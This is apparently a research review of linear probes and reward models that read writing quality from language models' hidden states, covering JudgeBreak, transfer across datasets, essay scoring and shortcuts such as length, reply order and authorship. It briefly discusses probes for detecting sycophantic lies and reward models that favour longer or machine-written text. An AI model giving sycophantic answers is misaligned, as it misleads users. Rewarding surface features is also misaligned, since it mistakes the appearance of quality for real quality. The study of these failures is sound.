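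The abstract doesn't state whether the cross-validation was nested, so the search over layers may have inflated the probes' accuracy. It also leaves out the number of pairs in each setting, the layer used as the baseline for the 8-point gain, and how the researchers kept texts that appear in several pairs from being used for both fitting and testing.

### The 96 per cent result

*JudgeBreak* interprets the creative-writing result as a sign that training on human preferences can make a reward model favour writing that experts like less. But if humans wrote the better story in most pairs and machines wrote the worse one, a probe could score 96 per cent by recognising human writing, and a reward model could score 11 to 15 per cent by preferring machine writing.

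The abstract doesn't name the dataset or describe how the researchers built the pairs. The 14 expert-rated dimensions match the 14 tests in *Art or Artifice?*, so that is probably the source. It has 48 stories, 12 from the *New Yorker* and 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Each model wrote its stories from one-sentence plot summaries of the *New Yorker* ones and was prompted to expand them until the lengths differed by less than 200 words. Length therefore can't explain much of the result, but whether a human or a model wrote the story could, because the human stories passed 84.7 per cent of the tests, compared with 8.7 per cent for GPT-3.5, 27.9 for GPT-4 and 30.0 for Claude.

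From these pass rates we can estimate how well authorship alone would predict the experts' verdicts. Let h be the human stories' pass rate on a test and m the machine stories' pass rate. Take pairs of one human and one machine story in which exactly one passed. If the two verdicts are independent, always choosing the human story is right with probability

h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)]

For the test about endings, h is 0.917 and m is 0.203, which gives 98 per cent. The average over all 14 tests is 96 per cent, the same as *JudgeBreak*'s figure for probes.

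The result depends heavily on how the pairs are formed. The table also gives the result when any story that passed can be paired with any story that failed. If both stories in a pair have the same kind of author, the rule picks one at random.

| Pairs | Always prefer human | Always prefer machine |
|---|---|---|
| One human story, one machine story | 96% | 4% |
| Any two stories | 77% | 23% |

With the first kind of pair, authorship alone could produce both of *JudgeBreak*'s numbers. A reward model that preferred the machine story nine times out of ten, regardless of which story passed, would score about 13 per cent. With the second kind, authorship alone can't explain the results, because the probes scored above 77 per cent and the reward models below 23. The matching figures of 96 may therefore be a coincidence, but until we know which kind of pair was used, we can't treat the result as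 evidence that probes recognise good writing.

There is independent evidence that reward models score machine-written stories higher than human-written ones. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick the preferred story out of four. Several did worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and one scored 14.9 per cent. Existing reward models did markedly worse when a human had written the preferred story and language models had written the others than when language models had written all four.

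Even if the probes agree with the experts only because they detect authorship, the reward models still failed, because the experts did think the human stories were better. They ranked the *New Yorker* story first in its group of four 89 per cent of the time. A probe that simply favoured human writing would therefore score well on these stories, which makes the probes' results harder to interpret. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) points out that the human stories are all highly literary, with no casual or middling writing, which may exaggerate the gap between humans and machines. The gap was similar in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), where trained annotators found the human text more creative in 88 of 100 pairs. But people rated the human and machine stories in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* about equally, so a probe that detected human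 authorship would be of little use for predicting those ratings.

A better test would compare stories by the same author. Claude's 12 stories passed 30 per cent of the tests, so each test would give about 30 pairs of one passing and one failing story. If a probe fitted to other stories still did well on these pairs, it would have to be using something other than authorship. With only 12 stories the estimate would be imprecise, but still more informative than the 96 per cent.

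### Probes had labels and the judges did not

In *JudgeBreak*'s main comparison, as with RepEval and INSPECTOR, only the probes had labelled examples from each setting. If advertising professionals value brevity and academic reviewers value detail, a probe can learn both standards from its examples, while the other judges have to infer them without examples.

Training on human labels can produce a lead like this without any probe. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories that people had compared. On separate pairs from the same source, these models agreed with people 78 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without such training.

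*JudgeBreak* partly addressed the problem by optimising the GPT-5.4 judge's prompt with DSPy, a software framework that can use labelled examples to find better prompts. This narrowed the gap with the probes on some tasks, but the judge still did worse on the hardest creative and specialised tasks, and its verdicts still depended on the order of the texts. A prompt can convey only part of what labelled examples contain, so training a judge's weights on the same labels as the probes would be more informative.

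Mukherjee and Sitaram made this comparison on other data, with mixed results. Given the same labels, a deliberately simple probe with only 41 parameters raised average accuracy from 55 to 63 per cent, while LoRA training of the judge raised it to 72. A larger probe might have come closer to LoRA. In a separate test with 3,349 labels, updating all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model lowered its accuracy from 70 to 66 per cent, while a probe on the original model reached 75. However, they hadn't tuned the training settings, and much of the fall came from one safety benchmark.

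*JudgeBreak* therefore supports the claim that someone with labelled texts may do better with a probe than with an off-the-shelf judge. It doesn't show that Qwen3-32B's hidden states represent quality better than GPT-5.4 does, or that training a probe is the best way to use the labels.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

In *JudgeBreak*, every method stalled at about 57 per cent on PRISM and on creativity criteria from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on two anonymous chatbots' answers. The abstract attributes both results to disagreement among the raters.

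Suppose that in every pair of stories, 60 per cent of readers prefer one story and 40 per cent prefer the other, and that each label comes from one randomly chosen reader. A readout that always picks the more popular story would match the label 60 per cent of the time on average, which is the highest accuracy any method could achieve using only the stories.

The maximum accuracy is higher if each label is a majority vote. When six readers in ten prefer story A, the majority prefers A about 68 per cent of the time with five readers per pair, and about 85 per cent with 25. A perfect readout would score the same percentages, although four readers in ten would still disagree with it.

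A readout's accuracy can also exceed the rate at which people agree with one another. Two random readers in the example agree in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of cases, because each sometimes holds the minority view. This helps to explain how Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes could reach 75.6 per cent on MT-Bench, where they put agreement between two people at 64.6 per cent and note that it is not a strict ceiling. The 64.6 per cent figure is also close to Zheng and colleagues' rate with ties counted as votes. Without ties, that rate was above 80 per cent, so the probes didn't necessarily predict people's choices better than another person would.

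Different methods might level off at the same accuracy because they all fail to capture the same thing, or because the texts are too similar for anyone to have a stable preference, so a plateau doesn't prove that people disagree. If 57 per cent were the ceiling, each label came from one person and every pair were equally divisive, then readers would split 57 to 43 on each pair.

The second possibility is plausible for PRISM. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that the chatbots had to keep their replies under 50 words. After the first turn of a conversation, the participant rated two replies from the same model, which differed only because of random sampling. Many choices between such replies may have been close to arbitrary. We can't measure how often people disagreed about them, since each conversation had only one rater.

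A low ceiling can also result from consistent but differing tastes. If half of all readers always prefer the more formal reply and half always prefer the more casual one, a readout based only on the text can't beat 50 per cent, but one that also takes account of who is reading could be right every time. So 57 per cent may be a limit on scoring PRISM's texts with a single standard of quality, rather than on predicting what its participants like.

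Chatbot Arena votes don't generally limit accuracy to such a low level. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes reached 63 per cent on them, though with different models and probably different pairs. Asking several people to vote on the same creative answers would show whether the lower figure for creativity comes from disagreement among voters.

### Explaining harm ratings with principal components

The same ceiling applies to numerical ratings. Li, Mire and colleagues measured how much of the variation in their harm ratings a linear model could explain from the principal components of a language model's hidden states. Their ratings measure harmfulness rather than text quality, but researchers use the same method for quality, and with 100 ratings of every request, the disagreement between raters is visible.

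They ran each of the 150 requests through Qwen3-4B and averaged the last layer's hidden states over all tokens. The first 42 principal components of these averages contained 64 per cent of the variance, and the first 119 contained 95 per cent. They then predicted the ratings from the components with lasso regression, whose penalty on the weights sets many of them to exactly zero. The table gives R², the share of the variance in the ratings that each model explained. The interpretable features include whether a request involves crime, self-harm or harm to children.

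| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| 42 interpretable features | 0.273 |
| First 42 principal components | 0.339 |
| 70 components, selected from the first 119 | 0.391 |

Li, Mire and colleagues treat an R² of 0.391 as a practical upper bound for sparse linear models of this kind. How low that is depends on whether they were predicting individual or mean ratings, which their appendix leaves unclear. It describes the target as the mean ratings, but also refers to the regression procedure from their main analysis, which they fitted to individual ratings. Suppose that 40 per cent of the variance in individual ratings comes from differences between requests and 60 per cent from differences between people's reactions to them. A readout that predicted every request's true average perfectly would have an R² of only 0.40 on individual ratings, but about 0.99 on the averages of 100 people, because averaging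 cancels most of the individual variation. So 0.391 could be close to the best possible result for individual ratings, but would be mediocre for averages.

The figures may also be too high, because Li, Mire and colleagues don't describe testing the regressions on new requests. In a regression without a penalty, 42 random predictors would explain about 28 per cent of the variance in the average ratings of 150 requests, and 70 would explain about 47 per cent. Lasso's penalty reduces this overfitting but doesn't eliminate it.

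Other choices could have made the figures too low. The researchers used only the last layer of one small model, and PCA may have discarded low-variance directions that matter for harm. They set aside 50 requests to test GPT-4.1's predictions, and could use the same split here by fitting the components and the regression on the other 100. Calculating R² separately for individual and average ratings would then show how much of the low R² comes from the readout and how much from disagreement between raters.

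## Transfer to new datasets, writing tasks and criteria

The argument's fourth premise is that a direction still measures the same thing on new texts, and how far this holds depends on what is new about them. Probes trained on school essays about some topics still grade essays on other topics fairly well, but probes trained on one set of rated summaries or stories do much worse on another set. Readouts found without labels transfer better than most supervised probes in the one study that compares them, probably because they pick up how the model itself would rate the text, which need not match what readers want.

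### Six kinds of shift

Suppose we have fitted a readout to coherence ratings of summaries of political news. The table lists ways in which the next use of the readout could differ from this one.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Texts only | more summaries of political news |
| Topic | summaries of sports news |
| Genre | short stories |
| Criterion | fluency instead of coherence |
| Prompt wording | "Does this summary hang together?" instead of "Is this summary coherent?" |
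| Model | Qwen's hidden states instead of Llama's |

A direction found in one model can't be used in another. The two models' hidden states may differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the 500th number in one doesn't correspond to the 500th in the other. Only the method for finding a direction can be reused, and in JudgeBreak the best layers differed between architectures.

Most of the earlier results come from testing on new texts from the same source as the texts used for fitting, although RepEval's directions came from datasets unrelated to most of its tests. Chi and colleagues test on new essay topics, as do Zuo, You and colleagues (2026) in *From Texts to Scores*. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) also changes the writers and raters, and usually the language. When Maiya and colleagues move a readout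 from one dataset to another, the genre, criterion, prompt wording and raters can all change together, so we can't attribute a fall in agreement to any one of them.

### From one dataset to another

Maiya and colleagues fitted readouts for Llama 3.1 70B on each of their six main datasets and tested them on the other five. The table gives F1 on the three text-quality datasets, first for the supervised probe and then for the unsupervised PCA readout.

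| Fitted on | Newsroom | SummEval | HANNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | – | 0.66 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.71 |
| SummEval | 0.63 / 0.77 | – | 0.62 / 0.71 |
| HANNA | 0.65 / 0.77 | 0.63 / 0.76 | – |
| ROCStories | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| MCTACO | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| CaTeRS | 0.64 / 0.77 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.59 / 0.70 |

Supervised probes fitted on one text-quality dataset scored 0.62 to 0.67 on the other two. Probes fitted on ROCStories and MCTACO, which test common sense, scored 0.71 to 0.78 on the same texts, although their training data contained no ratings of text quality.

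A possible reason is that the labels in ROCStories and MCTACO nearly always match the PCA readout's choice, so fitting a probe to them is almost the same as fitting it to that readout. PCA readouts from the other datasets scored 0.98 or 0.99 on ROCStories and 0.95 on MCTACO, compared with 0.70 to 0.78 on the remaining four datasets. The probes trained on ROCStories and MCTACO scored within 0.01 of the PCA readouts on all three text-quality datasets. In the other four datasets, the labels differ from the PCA readout's choice on perhaps a quarter of the pairs, and a supervised probe adjusts its direction to fit those cases.

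Maiya and colleagues suggest that this adjustment captures task-specific information and so moves the direction away from features common to all the tasks. But some of the adjustment may be noise, because a probe with 8,192 weights can fit all 5,000 training labels, including the raters' mistakes and their liking for particular summaries.

CaTeRS gives reason to doubt that differences in taste fully explain the transfer results. Its questions about which event came first have right answers, yet the probes trained on it transferred worst to text quality, at 0.58 to 0.64. Refitting the probes with a heavier penalty on the weights would help separate the two explanations, because transfer should improve a lot if the problem is noise and less if the raters want different things.

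On each text-quality dataset, the PCA readouts' F1 varies by at most 0.01 depending on which dataset supplied the direction. PCA apparently found nearly the same direction every time, so the 30 transfer results are closer to six measurements of one readout than to 30 independent successes.

### Why near-zero cosines can mislead

The directions also fit this account. Maiya and colleagues compared them by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Most pairs of unsupervised directions had a cosine above 0.7 in magnitude, while the cosines between supervised directions clustered tightly around zero.

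The supervised probes have something in common, since the ROCStories probe scored 0.96 on MCTACO and the MCTACO probe scored 0.99 on ROCStories.

The ordinary cosine gives every coordinate the same importance, even those that hardly vary between texts and so hardly affect the scores. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend a version that weights coordinates by how much they vary:

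cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

u and v are the two directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the new dataset. The result is the correlation between the two directions' scores on the new texts.

Suppose hidden states have three uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100, 1 and 1, and let u = (1, 3, 0) and v = (1, 0, 3). The ordinary cosine between u and v is 1/10, so the directions are almost perpendicular. But the correlation between their scores is 100/109, or about 0.92, because both use the first coordinate, which varies much more than the others. The two directions would therefore rank most texts in a similar order.

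On 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks, the weighted cosine between a probe and one fitted to the target data explained at least 93 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 6 to 72 per cent for the ordinary cosine. But calculating the weighted cosine requires labels from the target dataset, which could be used to test the probe directly, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

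The near-zero cosines are therefore weak evidence that each dataset has its own notion of quality. The F1 scores of 0.62 to 0.67 are more informative, and suggest that the supervised probes share something useful, but less than the PCA readouts do.

### What the unsupervised readout carries over

If one direction works for summaries, story endings and the order of events, it probably doesn't represent text quality as such. In all six datasets, the prompt contains a question about which of two choices better meets some standard, followed by an answer. The hidden state at the end may reflect whether that answer agrees with the model's own judgement. The prompt would then supply the criterion, and the direction would only separate answers that match this judgement from answers that don't. Maiya and colleagues similarly suggest that their readouts, especially the unsupervised ones, may track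 a model's belief in what it has just said rather than the evaluation itself.

This would be an advantage when the criterion changes. To score stories for surprise instead of coherence, one could change a few words in the prompt and keep the same direction, whereas a supervised probe fitted to coherence ratings might need new ratings.

Even a readout that transfers perfectly is limited by how well the model's judgements of quality match people's. If the model's judgements match a magazine editor's choice for 60 per cent of story pairs, the readout will still be wrong about the other 40 per cent. On HANNA, the PCA readouts scored about 0.71 whichever dataset they were fitted on, so better transfer would not have raised this figure. More accurate scores would require labels from people whose taste matters, or a model whose judgements are closer to theirs.

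Maiya and colleagues also tested the readouts on LLMBar, a dataset for testing whether judges can tell which of two answers follows an instruction. Its makers designed some subsets to trick automatic judges. The readouts were fitted only on the ordinary subsets, so the probes had no labelled examples of the tricks, and then tested on the tricky ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, the readouts and prompting both did worse on the tricky subsets, but on all but one of them the readouts' performance fell much less than prompting's.

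### New essay tasks

School essays allow a more controlled test because the writers are similar. Each of ASAP's eight sets of essays answers a different question, or task. For each task, Chi and colleagues fitted probes on the other seven and tested them on that one.

Chi and colleagues used the output of a single attention head rather than a layer's whole hidden state. Attention heads are the parallel parts of a layer that gather information from other tokens. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and each head outputs 128 numbers. The team fitted a separate ridge probe to each of these 1,024 heads.

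The best heads of Qwen3-8B had an average kappa of 0.654, compared with 0.597 for KAES, the best earlier system. Even Qwen3-0.6B reached 0.622. For the essays' overall grade, Qwen3-8B's kappa was 0.709, not far below the 0.754 that Uto reports between two human raters.

However, Chi and colleagues chose the best head on the test set, so, as they acknowledge, the comparison doesn't show that their method is better. The choice relies on grades from the task that is supposed to be new, so the chosen head may just happen to suit that task. Luck in the sample of essays is a smaller concern, since most tasks have well over a thousand essays.

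Suppose the 1,024 heads' kappas on a new task average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best head would then reach about 0.66. If the heads' kappas on the seven training tasks correlate at 0.8 with their kappas on the new task, the head that does best on the training tasks would reach about 0.63 on the new one. That loss of 0.03 would be about half of Qwen3-8B's lead over KAES. One could measure the real loss by leaving out each training task in turn, choosing the head on the other six, and comparing it with the best head on the task left out.

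Some of the remaining error may come from a difference in scale, if the new task's essays get higher or lower grades than the training essays. Reporting Spearman correlations as well as kappa would show how much of the error comes from misranking the essays.

### Genre and the trouble with task 7

The eight tasks also differ in genre. Tasks 1 and 2 ask for an argument, tasks 3 to 6 for a response to a passage, and tasks 7 and 8 for a story. Qwen3-8B's kappas were between 0.66 and 0.72 on the first six tasks, but 0.52 on task 7 and 0.60 on task 8. When one story task is held out for testing, the training data includes only one story task, so the lower kappas seem to be the effect of a new genre.

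Another experiment complicates this explanation. Chi and colleagues removed task 7 from the training data of the Llama-2 probes and tested them on the other tasks. Kappa rose most on task 8, by an average of 6 per cent, including 14 per cent for content and 23 per cent for conventions such as spelling and punctuation. It should have fallen most there if the probes needed training examples of the same genre. The largest fall was 3 per cent, for content in task 3.

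Task 7's graders may have applied these criteria differently from graders of the other tasks, or its grades may be distributed differently. Either way, adding training tasks doesn't always help, even when they share a genre with the target task. A user would also struggle to know which task to leave out, because Chi and colleagues used grades for the target tasks to find the benefit of leaving one out.

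### Linear and nonlinear probes on new tasks

Chi and colleagues compared their linear probes with small neural networks that have one hidden layer of 256 units. The table shows kappas for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the tasks that have grades for each trait.

| Trait | KAES | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 0.679 | 0.709 | 0.689 |
| Content | 0.594 | 0.649 | 0.639 |
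| Language | 0.595 | 0.670 | 0.619 |
| Organisation | 0.543 | 0.590 | 0.296 |
| Word choice | 0.636 | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.574 | 0.669 | 0.358 |
| Conventions | 0.476 | 0.542 | 0.325 |

They interpret the gap as a sign that the models encode these traits linearly. But a network of this kind can reproduce any linear probe exactly, so it can extract at least as much information from the hidden states. It did worse because of what it learned from the training tasks.

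The network failed on traits that are graded in only a few tasks. Only tasks 1, 2, 7 and 8 have grades for organisation and conventions, and only tasks 1, 2 and 8 for word choice and sentence fluency. These tasks include both arguments and stories, so the network had two or three dissimilar training tasks for each trait. It probably learned peculiarities of those tasks that a simpler probe could not fit. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes when the next task will be different, whether or not the models encode quality linearly.

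Zuo and colleagues analysed eight models on ASAP++, CSEE (English essays by Chinese students) and ENEM (Portuguese essays from Brazil's national school exam). They found a smaller difference, in the other direction, with nonlinear probes giving only marginal and inconsistent improvements over linear ones. The quality information transferred partially between essay tasks, even though their scoring rubrics differed. Finding this pattern in two languages suggests that it isn't limited to American schools, but doesn't show that a probe fitted to English essays could grade Portuguese ones.

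They also identified individual neurons (single numbers inside the model) that correlate strongly with essay scores. For longer essays, more of these neurons were in deeper layers. The best layer for predicting scores could therefore depend on essay length, so a layer chosen using short essays might work less well for grading long ones.

### New traits and new instructions

To see whether the same trait has the same direction in different tasks, Chi and colleagues extended the mean difference to several grades. If mᵢ is the average head output for essays with grade i, the direction is the sum of the differences for every pair of grades:

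v = Σ (mⱼ − mᵢ), over all i < j

With grades from 1 to 4, this equals −3m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + 3m₄. The weight on each grade's average doesn't depend on how many essays received that grade, so rare grades can add a lot of noise.

Within a task, the directions for different traits were often similar. Their average cosine was above 0.8 for most models in tasks 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, and ranged from about 0.6 to above 0.85, depending on the model, in tasks 4, 5 and 7. Across tasks, the cosines for language and narrativity were consistently above 0.7, but those for other traits were scattered or low. Chi and colleagues find this unsurprising for content, since good content depends on the question.

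They conclude that the models adapt their standards to the trait and the type of essay. But the high cosine similarities within a task could also arise because graders who like an essay tend to give it high grades for everything. A direction for organisation may therefore mostly measure general quality, and a probe fitted to organisation could agree well with grades for word choice in the same task without capturing either trait specifically. A better test of whether a readout follows its criterion would use essays with good organisation and poor word choice, or the reverse.

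Chi and colleagues also varied the model's input, using Llama-2-7b-chat. The table gives the average kappa over the eight tasks.

| Input | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Essay question, essay and instruction | 0.652 |
| Essay and instruction | 0.576 |
| Essay question and essay | 0.541 |
| Essay only | 0.527 |

Asking the model to evaluate a trait therefore makes that trait easier to read from its hidden states, even though the model never writes an answer. But the experiment repeats the whole procedure for each kind of input, so it doesn't test whether a direction found with one wording works with another. Zuo and colleagues found that quality representations are robust across prompting strategies, but a probe that works well under every wording when refitted each time may still fail if someone rewords the prompt after fitting it. Until someone tests this for text quality, the safest course is to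 keep the prompt used to fit the probe.

### New writers, raters and languages

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan point out that the ASAP essays all come from similar American students. For their own, much harder test, they collected 6,049 essays by language learners from nine datasets in seven languages, labelled on the European proficiency scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (near-native). They fitted linear and nonlinear probes to seven embedding models, which are language models trained to turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison.

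On new essays from the same nine datasets, the probes had an average kappa of 0.587. When the test essays came from a dataset left out of the training data, the average fell to 0.379. No combination of model and probe averaged more than 0.52 on the left-out datasets, even at its best layer.

They compared these results with a baseline that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. Its kappa was 0.446 on the familiar datasets and 0.336 on the new ones, so the probes' average lead over this baseline fell from 0.141 to 0.043.

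The likely reason is that knowing which dataset an essay comes from helps a lot in predicting its level. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 are at level A2 or B1, while in one of the English datasets only one of 488 essays is below B1. A probe can therefore learn to give low levels to Italian essays and high levels to essays like those English ones, without measuring writing quality. This works on new essays from the same datasets but not on a new dataset.

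The fall may exaggerate the probes' weakness, though, because the datasets use different rating methods. In one, an essay's level is that of the course the learner was attending, and in another, 37 judges compared essays in pairs. Even a perfect measure of proficiency would disagree with some of these labels. Kappa also tends to be lower when nearly all the essays have one of two levels, as in the Italian dataset, because there is less real variation to detect.

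Transfer to a new language may be particularly difficult. *CrossHallu* (2026) found that probes for detecting a language model's false statements generally transferred better to new subject areas than to new languages.

New topics alone can be less damaging. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes to a language model's own preferences between tasks, leaving out one of 14 topics at a time. The baseline was a linear probe on an ordinary text embedding, which captures what a task is about. The probe on the model's hidden states beat this baseline on familiar topics, and by more on new ones. This is the opposite of what happened with the learner essays, and it is consistent with the probe having learned more than the peculiarities of its training texts.

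### Probes for correct answers

Researchers have studied transfer more thoroughly for probes that predict whether an answer is correct or a statement is true. Correctness and truth have clearer labels than text quality, but the results are still mixed.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean difference to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, from its hidden state just before it begins to answer. The paper measures success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets right scores higher than a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range of AUROCs across six models for a direction fitted on trivia questions.

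| Test questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 |

The direction fitted on trivia transferred well to other factual questions and even to simple arithmetic, but it did little better than guessing on word problems, which take several steps. A direction fitted on the word problems themselves did reasonably well on them, so the hidden states contained the information, but along a different direction.

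Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also fitted a classifier to question embeddings from a separate model. The classifier beat the direction on new trivia questions for five of the six models, but did worse on birth years and cities for all six. Like the supervised probes of Maiya and colleagues, it did best on familiar data but did not transfer best. Choosing a readout by its score on the original dataset can therefore mean passing over one that transfers better.

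Two studies seem to disagree about whether training on more varied tasks improves transfer. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) fitted correctness probes on seven datasets. Probes transferred between the three sets of general factual questions, but not to or from the biology and maths sets. A probe fitted on six datasets still did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe fitted on the seventh itself.

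Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Their probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, but were barely better than guessing (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. However, a single probe fitted on all the kinds of data, including the sycophantic lies, did well on every kind.

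The two results are compatible, because the successful probe was trained on examples of every kind it was tested on. A general direction can exist even if finding it requires examples of the new kind. The same may be true of text quality. Even if one direction works for essays, summaries and fiction, training on essays and summaries alone may not be enough to find it, so a researcher who wants to score fiction should include some rated fiction in the training data.

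Good transfer would not establish the third premise, because directions for other properties transfer too. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found that probes for machine authorship transfer strongly between datasets and have moderately similar directions even across separate benchmarks. If humans wrote most of the better texts in several datasets, a readout that only detected human authorship would transfer well among them.

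## Surface features mistaken for quality

The argument's third premise is that the direction tracks quality rather than something correlated with it. A probe can agree well with raters, and even transfer to new datasets, by detecting a text's length or authorship. Several quick checks can expose such shortcuts, but each misses some. Shortcuts also do more damage when someone uses the scores to pick the best of many texts.

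### Why a probe picks up length

A probe is trained only to predict the labels. If longer summaries usually got higher ratings, the probe gives length some weight. The same applies to bullet points, the order of two answers, specialist vocabulary or signs of machine writing, as long as the hidden states encode them.

This can happen even if the raters don't care about length at all. Suppose that ratings depend only on quality, and that better texts tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.5. The hidden states contain the exact length but only a noisy measure of quality, q, which has a correlation of 0.7 with true quality and errors unrelated to length. With every variable scaled to the same spread, the best linear prediction is

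rating ≈ 0.60 × q + 0.29 × length

The probe gives length about half as much weight as q, because a long text is probably better than q alone suggests. The weight on length would be zero only if q measured quality perfectly. More labels for similar texts would not remove it, since it already gives the best predictions for them. But on new texts where length and quality are unrelated, the probe would still score longer texts higher.

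### Two readouts with the same accuracy

Suppose raters preferred the longer text in 80 of 100 pairs. A readout that measures only length gets those 80 right and the other 20 wrong. A readout unaffected by length might get 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20 right, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 80 per cent.

A readout that uses length and one that uses quality differ in accuracy on a new set of pairs in which raters preferred the longer text only 40 per cent of the time. The table also includes a third readout that uses both, and its figures are based on the assumption that each readout keeps its accuracy on each type of pair.

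| Readout | Right when raters preferred the longer text | Right when raters preferred the shorter text | Accuracy, first set | Accuracy, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 40% |
| Unaffected by length | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Mixed | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84% | 62% |

The mixed readout does best on the first set, so a researcher who compares layers or probes by accuracy would choose it. Reporting accuracy separately for the two types of pair would reveal the problem without new ratings. The estimate for the rarer type would be rough, though, because with 20 pairs and a true accuracy of 80 per cent, its standard error is 9 points.

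### Reply order

Shortcuts other than length can be the bigger problem. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) reports that on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose between two chatbot replies, picking the longer reply matches the human choice only 51.8 per cent of the time. Kirin still had to withdraw much higher accuracies because of a shortcut based on the order of the replies.

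The first version of the paper reported that a small neural network, reading the hidden states of a 2.6-billion-parameter model called Ouro, picked the preferred reply 95.2 per cent of the time. The replies came in random order during training, but the preferred reply always came first in the test. When Kirin reran the test, the network scored 94.9 per cent with the preferred reply first and 19.2 per cent with it second. In about three quarters of the pairs, it chose whichever reply came first.

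RepEval's comparison rule avoids this error by scoring each pair in both orders. When Kirin did the same, the network's accuracy on the full test set was 64.7 per cent.

Kirin had checked for an order effect in the first version by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. A positive score favoured the first reply, so swapping the replies should reverse the sign of the score. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.94, but this check could not detect a constant bonus for the first reply, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

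The order effect also distorted the choice of network, because the version with the highest accuracy under the original measurement was the one most biased towards the first reply. Accuracy measured that way peaked at 95.2 per cent after two passes through the training data and fell to 62.4 per cent after five. Measured with both orders, it rose slightly, from 63.7 to 65.3 per cent.

The first version also reported 84.5 per cent for a linear probe, but Kirin had tested the probe on examples derived from the pairs used to train it. When tested on separate pairs, with the ends of long conversations kept, the probe reached 61.5 per cent. This was still 8.6 points better than a regression on differences in length and in the size of the hidden states, so the probe also uses other information. These results come from one family of models and one dataset, but the same errors could occur in any pairwise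 test.

### Human and machine authorship

A probe trained to score quality is particularly likely to pick up on whether a human or a machine wrote the text, because authorship is so easy to read from hidden states. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* plots Llama-3-8B's hidden states for human and machine-written Wikipedia texts along their first two principal components. The two groups overlap in the first layer, but by layer 6 a straight line separates them, and they stay apart in all later layers. Nonlinear probes did worse than linear ones.

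The linear probes came close to their best performance with 10 to 100 labelled texts. A quality probe fitted to 100 rated stories could therefore learn authorship if humans wrote most of the good ones, as may have happened in *JudgeBreak*'s creative-writing test. PCA without labels can also pick up authorship, since this can be one of the main ways a mixed collection varies.

Testing a probe on a new source might not reveal this problem. The researchers trained probes on one part of a benchmark, such as Reddit posts, and tested them on the other parts, such as scientific abstracts. They did the same with languages, text generators and writing tasks. Their better type of probe had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.99 on the 16 test sets, averaged over the training sources.

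The direction also tracks how much a machine contributed to a text. Although the researchers fitted the probes only to the labels "human" and "machine", human texts got more machine-like scores the more heavily an AI system had edited them. If a quality readout includes this direction, polishing an essay with a chatbot could change its score without changing its quality. The score would rise if machines wrote the better texts in the training data and fall if humans did.

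The researchers caution that they have not established a universal direction for machine writing, because hidden states contain many possible confounders. But a direction that works only within one collection of texts can still distort the quality ratings for that collection.

### Biases in current reward models

Reward models are trained on far more preferences than most probes are, but they also pick up surface features. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one based on the DeBERTa model.

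One test of length bias used correct and incorrect answers to school maths problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. A language model then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words without changing the result. A reward model that judged only correctness would score the correct answer higher equally often before and after the expansion. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher, in per cent, and the effect of a correction described below.

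| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
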